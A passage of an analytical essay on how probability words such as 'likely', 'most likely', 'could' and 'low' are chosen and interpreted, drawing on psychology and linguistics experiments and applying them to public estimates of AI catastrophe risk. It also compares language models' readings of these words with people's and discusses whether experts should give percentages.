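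Many participants gave higher likelihoods to severe impacts, but the results varied by country. In a pilot study with 150 people, the effect appeared in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. In the main study, with 213, it appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in the Philippines or Malaysia. The share of participants who gave higher likelihoods to severe impacts overall was 79% in Vietnam, 61% in Indonesia, 52% in Malaysia and 47% in the Philippines. Because the results for Indonesia and the Philippines reversed between the studies, national differences are not a convincing explanation. Liefgreen and colleagues tentatively mention language as a possible explanation, because the survey was not in the Malaysian and Filipino participants' first language. When they used participants' own ratings of severity, higher severity went with higher likelihood in every country, though this is weaker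 evidence because the researchers did not control those ratings.

The same forecasters then translated warnings back into percentages. Overall, they gave higher numbers for severe impacts than for minor ones in the same likelihood category, though this again differed between countries. A severe impact can therefore raise the likelihood estimate twice, first when a forecaster chooses a higher category and again when a reader translates that category into a higher number. When the researchers described the practice of raising the likelihood because an impact was severe, only 17% to 32% of forecasters, depending on the country, preferred such a warning.

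A shifting threshold explains how forecasters choose probability words for dangerous outcomes, but not how readers interpret them. If the threshold falls when an outcome is dangerous, forecasters will use a high category at lower probabilities than usual. A reader who understood this would infer a lower number from a severe warning, but people infer a higher one. This seems to happen because of how people estimate dangers, or because they believe nobody would mention an improbable disaster without good reason, rather than because of what the words mean.

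### When rankings and numbers disagree

Fox and Levav (2000), in *Familiarity Bias and Belief Reversal in Relative Likelihood Judgment*, found that asking which of two events is more likely sometimes gives a different order from asking for the probability of each, though the two orders ought to match. In one study, they asked 135 Duke University business students about two coming contests with the University of North Carolina (UNC), one in men's basketball, which Duke students follow closely, and one in men's fencing, which most of them know very little about. One group compared Duke's chances in the two sports, and another compared UNC's.

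| Question | Chose basketball | Chose fencing |
|---|---|---|
| Which Duke win is more likely? | 75% | 25% |
| Which UNC win is more likely? | 44% | 56% |

If Duke is more likely to win at basketball than at fencing, then UNC is more likely to win at fencing than at basketball. About 75% of the second group should therefore have chosen fencing, but only 56% did. Different students answered the two questions, so no individual student contradicted themselves. Still, the gap suggests that the familiar sport had an advantage whichever team the question was about.

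Fox and Levav explain this with support theory, a psychological account on which people judge a probability by weighing evidence for a hypothesis against evidence for its negation. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for A, then:

P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(not-A))

Suppose a student can think of a lot of evidence about basketball, with strength 6 for a Duke win and 4 for a UNC win, but less about fencing, with strength 3 for Duke and 1.5 for UNC. The student then gives Duke a probability of 0.6 in basketball (6/10) and 0.67 in fencing (3/4.5). But Fox and Levav propose that people who are asked which win is more likely pay more attention to the evidence for each win than to the evidence against it. If the student compares only the evidence in favour, basketball is the choice for both Duke (6 versus 3) and UNC (4 versus 1.5). The student would then call a Duke win more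 likely in basketball than in fencing, despite giving it a lower probability.

In further studies, some people said which event was more likely, and others gave a probability for each event. Familiarity had less influence on the second group, in which fewer people rated the familiar event higher.

These results conflict with the view that "more likely" compares probabilities. They conflict just as much with the comparative-ordering view, because qualitative additivity also requires the order to reverse when both events are negated. Anyone who keeps either view has to treat the answers about fencing as errors, like the answers about Linda the bank teller.

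The same bias could distort answers in a reference lottery. An interviewer could check for it by also asking about the negations. If an analyst thinks an attack is more likely than a red ball, they should also think a ball of another colour is more likely than no attack.

### Models of how speakers choose a word

Some linguists have tried to infer the threshold for "probably" from what people say and understand. Herbstritt and Franke (2019), in *Complex probability expressions & higher-order uncertainty*, used an urn of ten balls, an unknown number of them red. In one experiment, 89 people imagined drawing some of the balls, saw how many were red, and put them back. They then completed the message "The next ball will … be red" with "certainly", "probably", "possibly", "probably not" or "certainly not". In another experiment, 145 people received such messages and guessed what was in the urn.

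People's choice of word depended on the size of the sample as well as the proportion of red balls. After drawing six red balls out of eight, people reliably chose "probably". After three out of four, the same proportion, they divided almost equally between "probably" and "possibly".

If every number of red balls in the urn is equally plausible at the start, the probability that the next ball is red is similar in the two cases, at 0.70 after three red balls out of four and 0.74 after six out of eight. Certainty about the urn's contents differs more. After six out of eight, at least six of the ten balls must be red, while after three out of four there is still a probability of about 0.18 that no more than half are. "Probably" seems to convey some information about how good the speaker's evidence is, as well as how probable the outcome is.

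Herbstritt and Franke fitted the answers with a model in four steps:

1. Each word has a threshold. "Probably red" is true if the proportion of red balls in the urn exceeds it.
2. A simple listener who hears a message rules out every urn that would make it false.
3. The speaker tends to choose the message that brings this listener's beliefs closest to the speaker's own.
4. A more sophisticated listener works back from the message to what the speaker probably saw.

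The thresholds estimated from the data were 0.247 for "possibly", 0.549 for "probably" (95% interval 0.500 to 0.594), and 0.949 for "certainly". The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's choices of message and at 0.74 with their guesses about the number of red balls.

The figure of 0.549 is less exact than it looks. With ten balls, every threshold from 0.5 up to just below 0.6 makes "probably red" true of the same urns, those with six or more red balls, so the experiment can't distinguish between these thresholds. The interval covers almost exactly that range. The finding is therefore that six red balls out of ten are enough for "probably" and five are not. This agrees with Yalcin's rule of one half and with the equivalent rule stated without a number. The result doesn't conflict with the game-show experiment, where there were often several rivals, because the balls here had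 at most two colours.

Thresholds alone also don't seem to explain how people choose between probability words. Few people would choose "likely" for a probability of 0.99, and people move gradually from one word to another as the probability rises. *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability* (van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke, 2022) compared models of this pattern. In some, each word has a sharp threshold, and the gradual pattern comes from speakers' goals and limitations. In another, the pattern is part of the word's meaning, so each word fits some probabilities better than others. The two approaches explained people's choices equally well. The fact that "likely" sounds best at around 70% is therefore no reason to think it means 70%.

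### People and language models

Language models now give many people forecasts in words, so researchers have begun to ask them the same questions. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven words and phrases, ten times each, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people. On average, the models put the words in the same order as people did and gave almost exactly 0, 50 and 100 for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models also disagreed with each other most about this word.

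For the other words, the models' numbers tended to be higher than people's. Petridis and colleagues report that the difference was larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", but only by 2.1 points on average. This gap, which they describe as suggestive, disappeared when the models had to explain their answers.

The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" were also more symmetrical, adding up to about 96, compared with 85 in the human benchmark. But Wintle and colleagues' human averages for the two words add up to 102 in sentences and 97 for the words alone, so the models may differ more from the older studies in the benchmark than from people today.

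In another test, each model chose a probability word for a number and later converted its own word back into a number. Most models' final numbers were reasonably close to the originals, but a few models did no better than chance. Asking for explanations made each model's answers more consistent and increased the differences between models. The same word from several systems could therefore correspond to different numbers.

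All these tests used words without a context. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who asked models to interpret a speaker's probability word about a particular statement. The models gave a higher number when they treated the statement as true, and this bias was much larger than in people. A model may therefore match the human average for "likely" on its own and still misinterpret a person who calls something likely that the model, because of its training, treats as unlikely.

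Close agreement between models and people may also become less informative. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses averages from a meta-analysis of 35 expressions to choose the phrase that matches a model's confidence. A model trained this way would reproduce human averages because its developers supplied them.

### Results that would favour one view

Both main views can explain why people so often read "likely" as a percentage in the seventies. Suppose the word means "more likely than not". On the probability-scale view, a hearer learns that the probability is above 0.5, and if every value from there to 1 is equally plausible, the average is 0.75. On the comparative-ordering view, the hearer learns only that the outcome ranks above its negation. To give a percentage, the hearer can compare the outcome with drawing a red ball from urns of 100 balls.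 Every urn with more than 50 red balls is a candidate, and the middle of that range is again about 75. More or larger surveys of the same kind would therefore not distinguish between these explanations.

An experiment with the two loaded dice could be more informative, because the 64 propositions have the same order of probability on both dice. If people called a 6 "very likely" only on the die where its probability is 0.9, they could not be relying on that order alone. This result would support a semantics based on a measure, though a defender of the comparative-ordering view could reply that people were comparing the dice with something else, such as urns. That reply would be less convincing if people made the distinction quickly and without thinking of any other chance device.

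The four World Cup sentences could test for finite additivity if speakers judged them without any mention of bets. If speakers saw that no probabilities fit the sentences and still found nothing wrong with their content, that would favour a weaker logic.

If people often confidently called an outcome likely but could not compare it with drawing a red ball from any urn holding between 60 and 90 red balls, they would be using "likely" without a precise probability in mind. That could count against theories based on a single probability measure. Theories based on incomplete rankings and those based on sets of measures both predict this pattern, so choosing between them would still require evidence about additivity.

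## Turning verbal warnings about AI catastrophe into numbers

In the raffle experiments, participants knew the prize, the time of the draw and how many tickets each rival held. People who hear a warning about AI usually know much less. To turn the warning into a probability, they need to know which event, period and alternatives the speaker had in mind, and any condition attached ("if someone builds it").

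Much public discussion uses "p(doom)", short for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, without specifying which outcomes count. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" for human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The definition can make a large difference to the probability. PauseAI, a campaign group, cites a forecasting study in which domain experts put existential risk from AI at 3% and AI catastrophe at 12%.

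### "The most likely result"

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that the "most likely result" of building a superhumanly smart AI, under anything like current circumstances, was that everyone on Earth would die. The event and the condition are clear, but the sentence doesn't list the alternative results. It also gives no time period, though he writes later in the piece that the deaths would come "shortly thereafter".

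On the probability-scale view, a superlative gives a lower bound that depends on the number of alternatives. Suppose that exactly one of n outcomes must happen if someone builds such an AI, and that extinction is more probable than each of the others. Then:

P(extinction, if built) > 1/n

If extinction is the most likely of n possible outcomes, its probability must be greater than 1/n. Otherwise, every other outcome would have a probability below 1/n, and the total would be less than 1. The wording doesn't imply a higher minimum, because extinction could have a probability barely above 1/n while the other outcomes shared the rest equally.

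If the only outcomes are extinction and survival, extinction needs a probability above 50% to be the most likely. But we can divide survival into three outcomes: people live on but permanently lose control, a small group uses AI to seize power, or things go well. Extinction could then be the most likely outcome at 28%, with each of the others at 24%, even though the total probability of survival would be 72%. With ten outcomes, extinction could be the most likely at just over 10%.

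The comparative-ordering view gives the same bound if the ranking also covers a fair lottery with n tickets. Suppose extinction were no more likely than a given ticket winning. The other outcomes are less likely than extinction, so each would also be less likely than a ticket winning. Qualitative additivity lets us combine comparisons between mutually exclusive outcomes, so the n outcomes together would be less likely than the n tickets together. This is impossible, because one of the outcomes is certain to happen and one of the tickets is certain to win. So extinction is more likely than a given ticket winning. The argument doesn't need finite additivity, so a superlative implies the same bound on both views.

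Yudkowsky's opinion was much stronger than this bound. In the next sentence of the article, he rejects the reading "some remote chance" and writes "that is the obvious thing that would happen". Near the end, he drops words for likelihood and writes that if we go ahead "everyone will die". He repeats this in an addendum of 31 March, with the condition that someone builds a sufficiently powerful AI in anything like present conditions. None of this follows from "most likely", and we still can't tell from it whether to write 0.9 or 0.999.

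A catalogue entry for the same article, listed as Yudkowsky (2023), *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, has an AI-generated abstract that says creating such an AI under current conditions is "highly likely" to cause extinction. The abstract reports Yudkowsky's opinion fairly, but only because of the surrounding sentences. A horse with a 15% chance can be the most likely winner of a twelve-horse race, but nobody would call it highly likely to win. If a speaker meant "most likely" in this sense, paraphrasing it as "highly likely" could lead readers to think a 28% risk was above 80%.

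### Conditions and chains of steps

The same article uses a plain "likely" when Yudkowsky writes that the "likely result" of humanity facing an opposed superhuman intelligence is "a total loss". This condition is narrower because it assumes that a hostile AI already exists. If the only alternative is anything better than a total loss, the one-half rule and the alternatives rule both put the probability above 1/2. If the threshold shifts, we need to know its value to get a figure. The model that predicted the game-show answers sets it at 0.63 for two outcomes.

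Yudkowsky adds comparisons, including one with a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a very strong chess program. Anyone who knows how such a game would go learns more from this than from the word "likely", because it gives them a benchmark near certainty. Either view can use that benchmark.

Arguments that AI will lead to catastrophe often have several steps, and the conclusion can be less likely than any one of them. Suppose it is likely that a superhuman AI would not care about us, and likely that such an AI would defeat us. If "likely" means more likely than not, each step may have a probability of only 0.51, and the two together 0.51 × 0.51, or about 0.26. With three such steps, the probability is only guaranteed to be above 1/8. A speaker can therefore call every step likely and think the conclusion unlikely without contradiction. Yudkowsky doesn't depend on such a chain,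 because his article also makes the claim about extinction directly.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave a more hedged warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes his prediction about a superintelligence built before alignment improves: "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". In that case, he continued, "most people could die".

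"I expect" describes Christiano's state of mind, and a listener can reasonably infer that he thinks loss of control is more likely than not, given the condition. "Could" gives almost no information about how probable mass death would be after that. Someone who gave loss of control a probability of 0.6, and mass death after it a probability of 0.05, would give the two together a probability of 0.03 and could still agree with the whole statement.

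In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Yoshua Bengio suggests that people consider, in sequence, better-defined events that could lead to catastrophe, instead of trying to predict the catastrophe directly. The FAQ includes a poll with four statements for experts to consider. If each answer is a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, we can multiply them, which we can't do with words like "likely".

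To compare a conditional warning with an unconditional one, we also need the probability of the condition. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said in September 2026 that the probability of human extinction within the next decade is over 10%. This figure already allows for the possibility that nobody builds a dangerous system in that time. If only superintelligence could cause extinction, then:

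P(extinction) = P(built) × P(extinction, if built)

Suppose there is a 50% probability that someone builds superintelligence within the decade. Hubinger's figure then implies a probability above 20% that extinction follows if they do. If someone else thinks extinction is 60% likely once superintelligence exists, but that superintelligence has only a 10% chance of arriving within the decade, their unconditional figure is 6%. They could say both "extinction is likely if we build it" and "extinction is unlikely in the next ten years".

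### Nuclear war, asteroids and coin tosses

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, regards any estimate of p(doom) as a wild guess, but according to Axios he considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". On both views, this ranks AI catastrophe below nuclear holocaust. A listener who thinks the probability of nuclear holocaust this century is 1% will conclude that the probability of AI catastrophe is well below 1%. A listener who puts nuclear holocaust at 30% can conclude only that AI catastrophe is well below 30%. A global nuclear war has never happened, so neither listener can check their estimate against past cases.

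"A lot" also matters because it concerns how far apart the two events are in likelihood, as well as their order. A probability measure can represent this distance. So can a ranking that includes draws from urns, since many draws would be more likely than AI catastrophe and less likely than nuclear holocaust.

According to second-hand reports, LeCun has made a more useful comparison. PauseAI's list of estimates gives LeCun's entry as "less likely than an asteroid", and TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* puts LeCun's figure below 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that scientists can estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts by extrapolating from thousands of observed small ones, and that data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would throw up enough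 dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. An asteroid strike can therefore serve as the urn in a reference lottery.

Even a known rate can be converted to a probability only over a stated period. If catastrophic asteroids struck once every million years on average, the probability of a strike would be about 0.01% over a century and 0.001% over a decade. "Less likely than an asteroid" would then mean below about 0.01% if the period is a century, or below about 0.001% if it is a decade.

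LeCun's "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) is not a probability of zero, because people have no concerns about many things that could happen.

PauseAI's list also includes familiar risks for comparison. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, with a probability of one in six, falls between the estimates of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Lina Khan, the former head of the US Federal Trade Commission. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Emad Mostaque, who founded the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He gives a p(doom) of 50%, which he calls "a coin toss", but for "an undefined time period". Without a defined period, his estimate is compatible with a constant risk of 1% a year, which would add up to 50% after 69 years, or 0.1% a year,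 which would take nearly seven centuries.

### "Could", "not zero" and "70% likely"

Many of the most widely repeated warnings don't use "likely". When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Coxon's claim that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The event and the period are unusually clear, but the probability is not. On Yalcin's account, "could", like "might", requires only a live possibility. On Lassiter's, it requires a probability above a threshold, which Coxon doesn't specify.

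Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the probability of extinction is "not zero". On the probability-scale view, this means that the probability is above 0. On the comparative-ordering view, it means that extinction is more likely than a contradiction. Her statement is also consistent with the 99.99% figure that AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given.

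Listeners will usually infer a low probability from a weak word, assuming that a speaker with a higher one in mind would have said something stronger. Coxon gives a reason to doubt this assumption, claiming that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, the choice of a weak word may depend more on the audience than on the speaker's opinion. Speakers also tend to choose stronger words for severe outcomes, and nobody can tell from the word alone which tendency has had more effect.

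The psychologist Gary Marcus replied to Coxon with a flat denial, titled *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (Marcus, 2026). This prediction has no word for likelihood, so there is no degree to convert into a number. We can infer that Marcus thinks extinction by 2030 is very improbable, but not what he thinks about extinction by 2040 or about lesser catastrophes. He adds that AI poses many real risks.

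Percentages remove some of these doubts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, has said that "AI doom is 70% likely", where "70%" is a measure phrase of the kind linguists discuss. The probability is explicit, but the statement leaves "doom" undefined and has no time frame.

In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was asked about the risk of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody has a good estimate. A set of probability measures with values from 0.05 to 0.5 represents this answer better than the midpoint, 27.5%, would. *If Anyone Builds It* also quotes Legg's view that prolonged suffering is "quite unlikely". If "unlikely" means only "less likely than not", it would also apply to extinction at every value in Legg's range except 50%.

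These are the ranges that follow from the words alone, where t is the threshold for "likely":

| Statement | Event | Period and condition | Compared with | Probability-scale view | Comparative-ordering view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: "most likely result" | Everyone dies | No period; if someone builds superhuman AI in present conditions | Other results, not listed | Above 1/n | Above one ticket in a fair lottery of n |
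| Yudkowsky: "likely result" | Total loss for humanity | No period; if humanity faces a hostile superhuman AI | Any better result | Above 1/2, or above t | Above any better result, or above a benchmark |
| LeCun: "a lot less likely" | AI doom | Neither stated | Nuclear holocaust | Well below the probability of nuclear holocaust | Below nuclear holocaust |
| Ibrahim: "not zero" | Human extinction | Neither stated | Nothing | Above 0 | Above a contradiction |
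| Kokotajlo: "70% likely" | AI doom | Neither stated | No doom | 0.7 | Level with a red ball from an urn with 70 in 100 |

### What a "low" risk is low in

Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Hubinger's post also described the risk from existing models as "low". This is consistent with a probability of extinction above 10%, because Hubinger expects the danger to come from future systems that can improve themselves. Without the word "existing", the two claims would seem to contradict each other.

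A rating of "low risk" is harder to convert into a number than "likely" because risk combines probability and consequence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, traces this definition to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre in 1711. A low risk could be an event that is improbable, one that is mild, or one whose probability multiplied by its harm is small.

These readings can rank the same risks differently. Imagine a model with a 5% chance of leaking a private file and a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Extinction is by far the lower risk if "low" grades probability, but the higher one if it grades probability multiplied by harm, because a one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths means 8,000 expected deaths. Expected deaths would fall below ten only if the probability were below about one in 800 million. "Low" could therefore cover a probability of several per cent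 on one reading, but only probabilities close to zero on another.

"Low" is also gradable, so its threshold can change depending on what the risk is compared with. A risk may be low compared with what Hubinger expects from later systems and still be far higher than airlines would accept. Neither account of "likely" settles these questions. AI companies would have a better model in the grid that Southeast Asian weather forecasters used in the experiment on severity, because it shows likelihood and severity separately.

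Some official findings don't state a degree of likelihood. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, concluded that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. This claim about capability implies a negligible probability that present systems will cause a loss of control, but leaves the probability for their successors unspecified.

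If an assessment uses a published table, readers can convert its words into numbers without any theory of meaning. But the official tables give different ranges for "likely", so if a report on AI used the word without naming a table, readers would have to choose between them or use their own sense of the word.

### Whether to ask for a percentage

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not rely on experts' percentages for AI catastrophe, though asking for them seems natural because words imply so little. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

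Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction from AI to estimate its risk this way. According to titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, extrapolating from deaths that AI has already caused would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but this would be the risk from current technology, not from the future technology people worry about.

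A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a reliable model, as with asteroid impacts. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on technical progress and on how governments respond, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

That leaves personal judgement. In a tournament in late 2022, forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. They ended far apart:

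| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's record on other questions is almost no evidence of how well they estimate very small probabilities. If one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, the second overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But the two differ only on the roughly 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%, and even there the penalty for the error is tiny. We would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident of seeing the first forecaster score better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

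Scoring may encourage forecasters to overstate rare risks. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who gives probability 0 to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while overstating a rare risk brings only a very small one.

The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismisses the essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. On that theory, someone can assign a probability to a unique event without any record of similar ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such probabilities in principle, so this reply doesn't answer their objection, which is to governments restricting what people do based on numbers that nobody can justify to those affected.

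Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, disputes the conclusion itself in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman argues that assigning probabilities to such events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. The chains of steps above show one way this is true. Someone who gives a probability for each step can discover that their answers don't fit their overall figure, which they couldn't do if they had only called each step "likely".

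One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They answer that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, and they recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The reader reasonably asked whether policies should also work well if the risk is high.

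The objection to unreliable numbers also applies to words. Calling extinction unlikely places it in the lower part of the same scale on the probability-scale view, and ranks it below survival on the comparative-ordering view. "Unlikely" is easier to defend than a percentage because it claims less, but it still needs evidence. If the evidence can't support a probability of 1% over one of 60%, it can't support "unlikely" either.

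Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive about how other people interpret the numbers. Lina Khan described a p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic, which baffled experts. Narayanan and Kapoor comment that this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call techno-optimistic. They describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Yet their comment also shows why a number can help. Because Khan gave one, everyone could see how unusual her idea of optimism was, which they couldn't have done if she had only said "I'm an optimist."

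Axios describes a similar gap around Hubinger's figure. Inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while people outside think of a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given a figure of 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". People who hear only the percentage miss that caveat.

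Another reader of the essay asked whether p(doom) accounts for people's efforts to prevent doom. An asteroid is less likely to wipe us out if we would try to divert it, but the lower risk is no reason not to try, since it depends on our trying. We can calculate the asteroid risk without any human response, but there is no obvious way to do this for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, though the difficulty comes from an unstated condition and so applies to "catastrophe is likely" too. In either case, a speaker can reduce it by describing the response they assume.

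### Reporting the evidence as well

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes a middle position and argues that policymakers should keep asking for probabilities. They should also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Three questions then have three different answers:

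- How confident can we be that a star will come up? We know of one star on six sides, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- How plausible is a star? Only two sides are definitely blank, so up to four could have stars, and the answer is 4/6. Lohn calls this Plausibility.
- How probable is a star? One of the three sides we have seen has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate.

A set of measures gives the same limits. The die has between one and four stars, so the probability of a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. (Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility don't always work as limits on a probability, particularly after someone has combined the opinions of experts who disagree.)

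For an expert on AI, Lohn records three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is C/(C + N). In one study, a group of people concerned about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.25, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001, which is 250 times lower. Both figures could come from the same evidence in favour of catastrophe:

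| Group | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |

In this case the groups would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't think this happened, since the groups' stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for it. But nobody had asked them the extra questions, so we can't tell from their probabilities alone where they disagreed.

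The extra questions would also clarify verbal warnings. "Could kill us all" is consistent with high Plausibility, even if there is little evidence that it will happen. "The obvious thing that would happen" implies high Belief. An expert who calls catastrophe "likely" may have strong evidence for it, or only slightly more evidence for it than against it, with most of the relevant facts unknown.

Lohn admits that these answers are as much an attempt to "quantify the unknowable" as probabilities are. Converting them back into a single probability is also somewhat arbitrary. Lohn's formula ignores I, so the concerned group's 0.25 is based on only the 0.2% that isn't ignorance. Dividing the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give a probability of 0.4995 from the same three numbers.

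## Disagreements in which one side uses words and the other numbers

Two people disagree about how probable a catastrophe is if no probability would make both of their statements true. We can check this without turning each statement into a single number. Suppose Nina says that an AI catastrophe is likely, Karl says that it is unlikely, and Omar says that its probability is 10%. Whether Omar disagrees with Nina or Karl depends on what they mean by "likely" and "unlikely".

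| Meaning of "likely" (or "unlikely") | Nina's "likely" conflicts with 10% | Karl's "unlikely" conflicts with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| More (or less) likely than not | always | never |
| Above (or below) a threshold | if the threshold is 10% or more | if the threshold is 10% or less |
| Ahead of every alternative (or behind at least one) | unless ten or more other outcomes share the rest | only if no alternative is above 10% |
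| Above (or below) a benchmark event | if the benchmark's probability is 10% or more | if the benchmark's probability is 10% or less |

### "Likely" against "10%"

If "likely" means more likely than not, Nina and Omar disagree under either view of the word, because a 10% chance of catastrophe leaves a 90% chance of no catastrophe.

Nina may only mean that catastrophe is more likely than any other single outcome. Her claim, like Yudkowsky's "most likely result", then requires only a probability above 1/n for n outcomes. At 10%, catastrophe can be the most likely outcome only if at least ten others share the remaining 90%. Few people who argue about AI have eleven outcomes in mind, so Nina and Omar probably still disagree.

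If Nina only ranks outcomes by how likely they are, her ranking conflicts with Omar's figure when no probability measure that fits the ranking gives AI catastrophe a probability of 10%. She might call catastrophe likely because she ranks it above nuclear war, a large asteroid strike and a pandemic worse than any on record. That ranking is compatible with 10%, because the other disasters could all be less probable than that. But if she also thinks catastrophe is more likely than rolling a six with a fair die, her ranking rules out 10%, since the probability of a six is about 17%.

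Nina may also be unable to say whether catastrophe is more or less likely than a draw with a 10% chance, in which case she neither accepts nor rejects Omar's figure. She might object that the evidence doesn't support anything so exact, but she would object to 60% for the same reason.

Even if "likely" means more likely than not, the two statements may not conflict if they are about different events, periods or conditions. If the risk is 10% in every decade, the probability of catastrophe between 2026 and 2100 is about 54%. Nina could be talking about the century and Omar about the next ten years, and they might have the same opinion. Or Nina might count a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe while Omar counts only extinction.

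Nina and Omar may also have different evidence. If Nina has seen test results that Omar hasn't, then on Yalcin's account her "likely" can be true relative to her information and his "10%" true relative to his. They still need to decide what to expect, but showing Omar the results would help more than arguing about the word "likely".

### "Unlikely" against "10%"

If Karl calls an outcome "unlikely" and Omar gives it a 10% probability, both can be right, because an outcome with that probability is less likely than not. Karl may even have a higher number in mind than Omar, since readers in Wintle and colleagues' experiments took "unlikely" to mean between 22% and 29% on average. Yet Karl will probably sound less worried than Omar.

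Even if both sides are right, they can still disagree about what to do, because the word "unlikely" doesn't settle that. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) imagines coming to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years. Extinction would still be less likely than not, but he wonders whether he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk.

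Gowers also calculates that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives on average. This assumes a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, so the result is the same whether the risk falls from 60% to 59.9% or from 10% to 9.9%. Nina and Omar can therefore agree on the value of such a reduction without agreeing on whether catastrophe is likely. Karl can agree too if by "unlikely" he means something like 10%. But if he means one in a million, even removing the risk entirely would save far fewer lives on average. "Unlikely" can describe both figures, so Omar should ask Karl which he means before they argue about policy.

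Some arguments about what to do hardly depend on the probability of extinction. Marcus believes that a decade of warnings about extinction has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. Someone who thinks the probability is 10% could make the same complaint.

### Pooling words and percentages

Suppose five experts consider the same catastrophe over the same period. Two call it likely, and the others put its probability at 5%, 10% and 20%. If a and b are the probabilities that the first two have in mind, then:

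mean = (a + b + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20) / 5

If "likely" means a probability above one half, a + b is more than 1 and at most 2, so the mean is between 27% and 47%. The median, the middle of the five ordered answers, is 20% for all such values of a and b.

| Reading of "likely" | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Barely above 50% | 27% | 20% |
| 55–80%, as in the US intelligence standard | 29–39% | 20% |
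| 73%, the average for Wintle and colleagues' sentences | 36% | 20% |
| 66–100%, as in the IPCC's table | 33–47% | 20% |

The median also suits the comparative-ordering view, because we only have to put the answers in order to find it, while calculating a mean requires numbers we can add.

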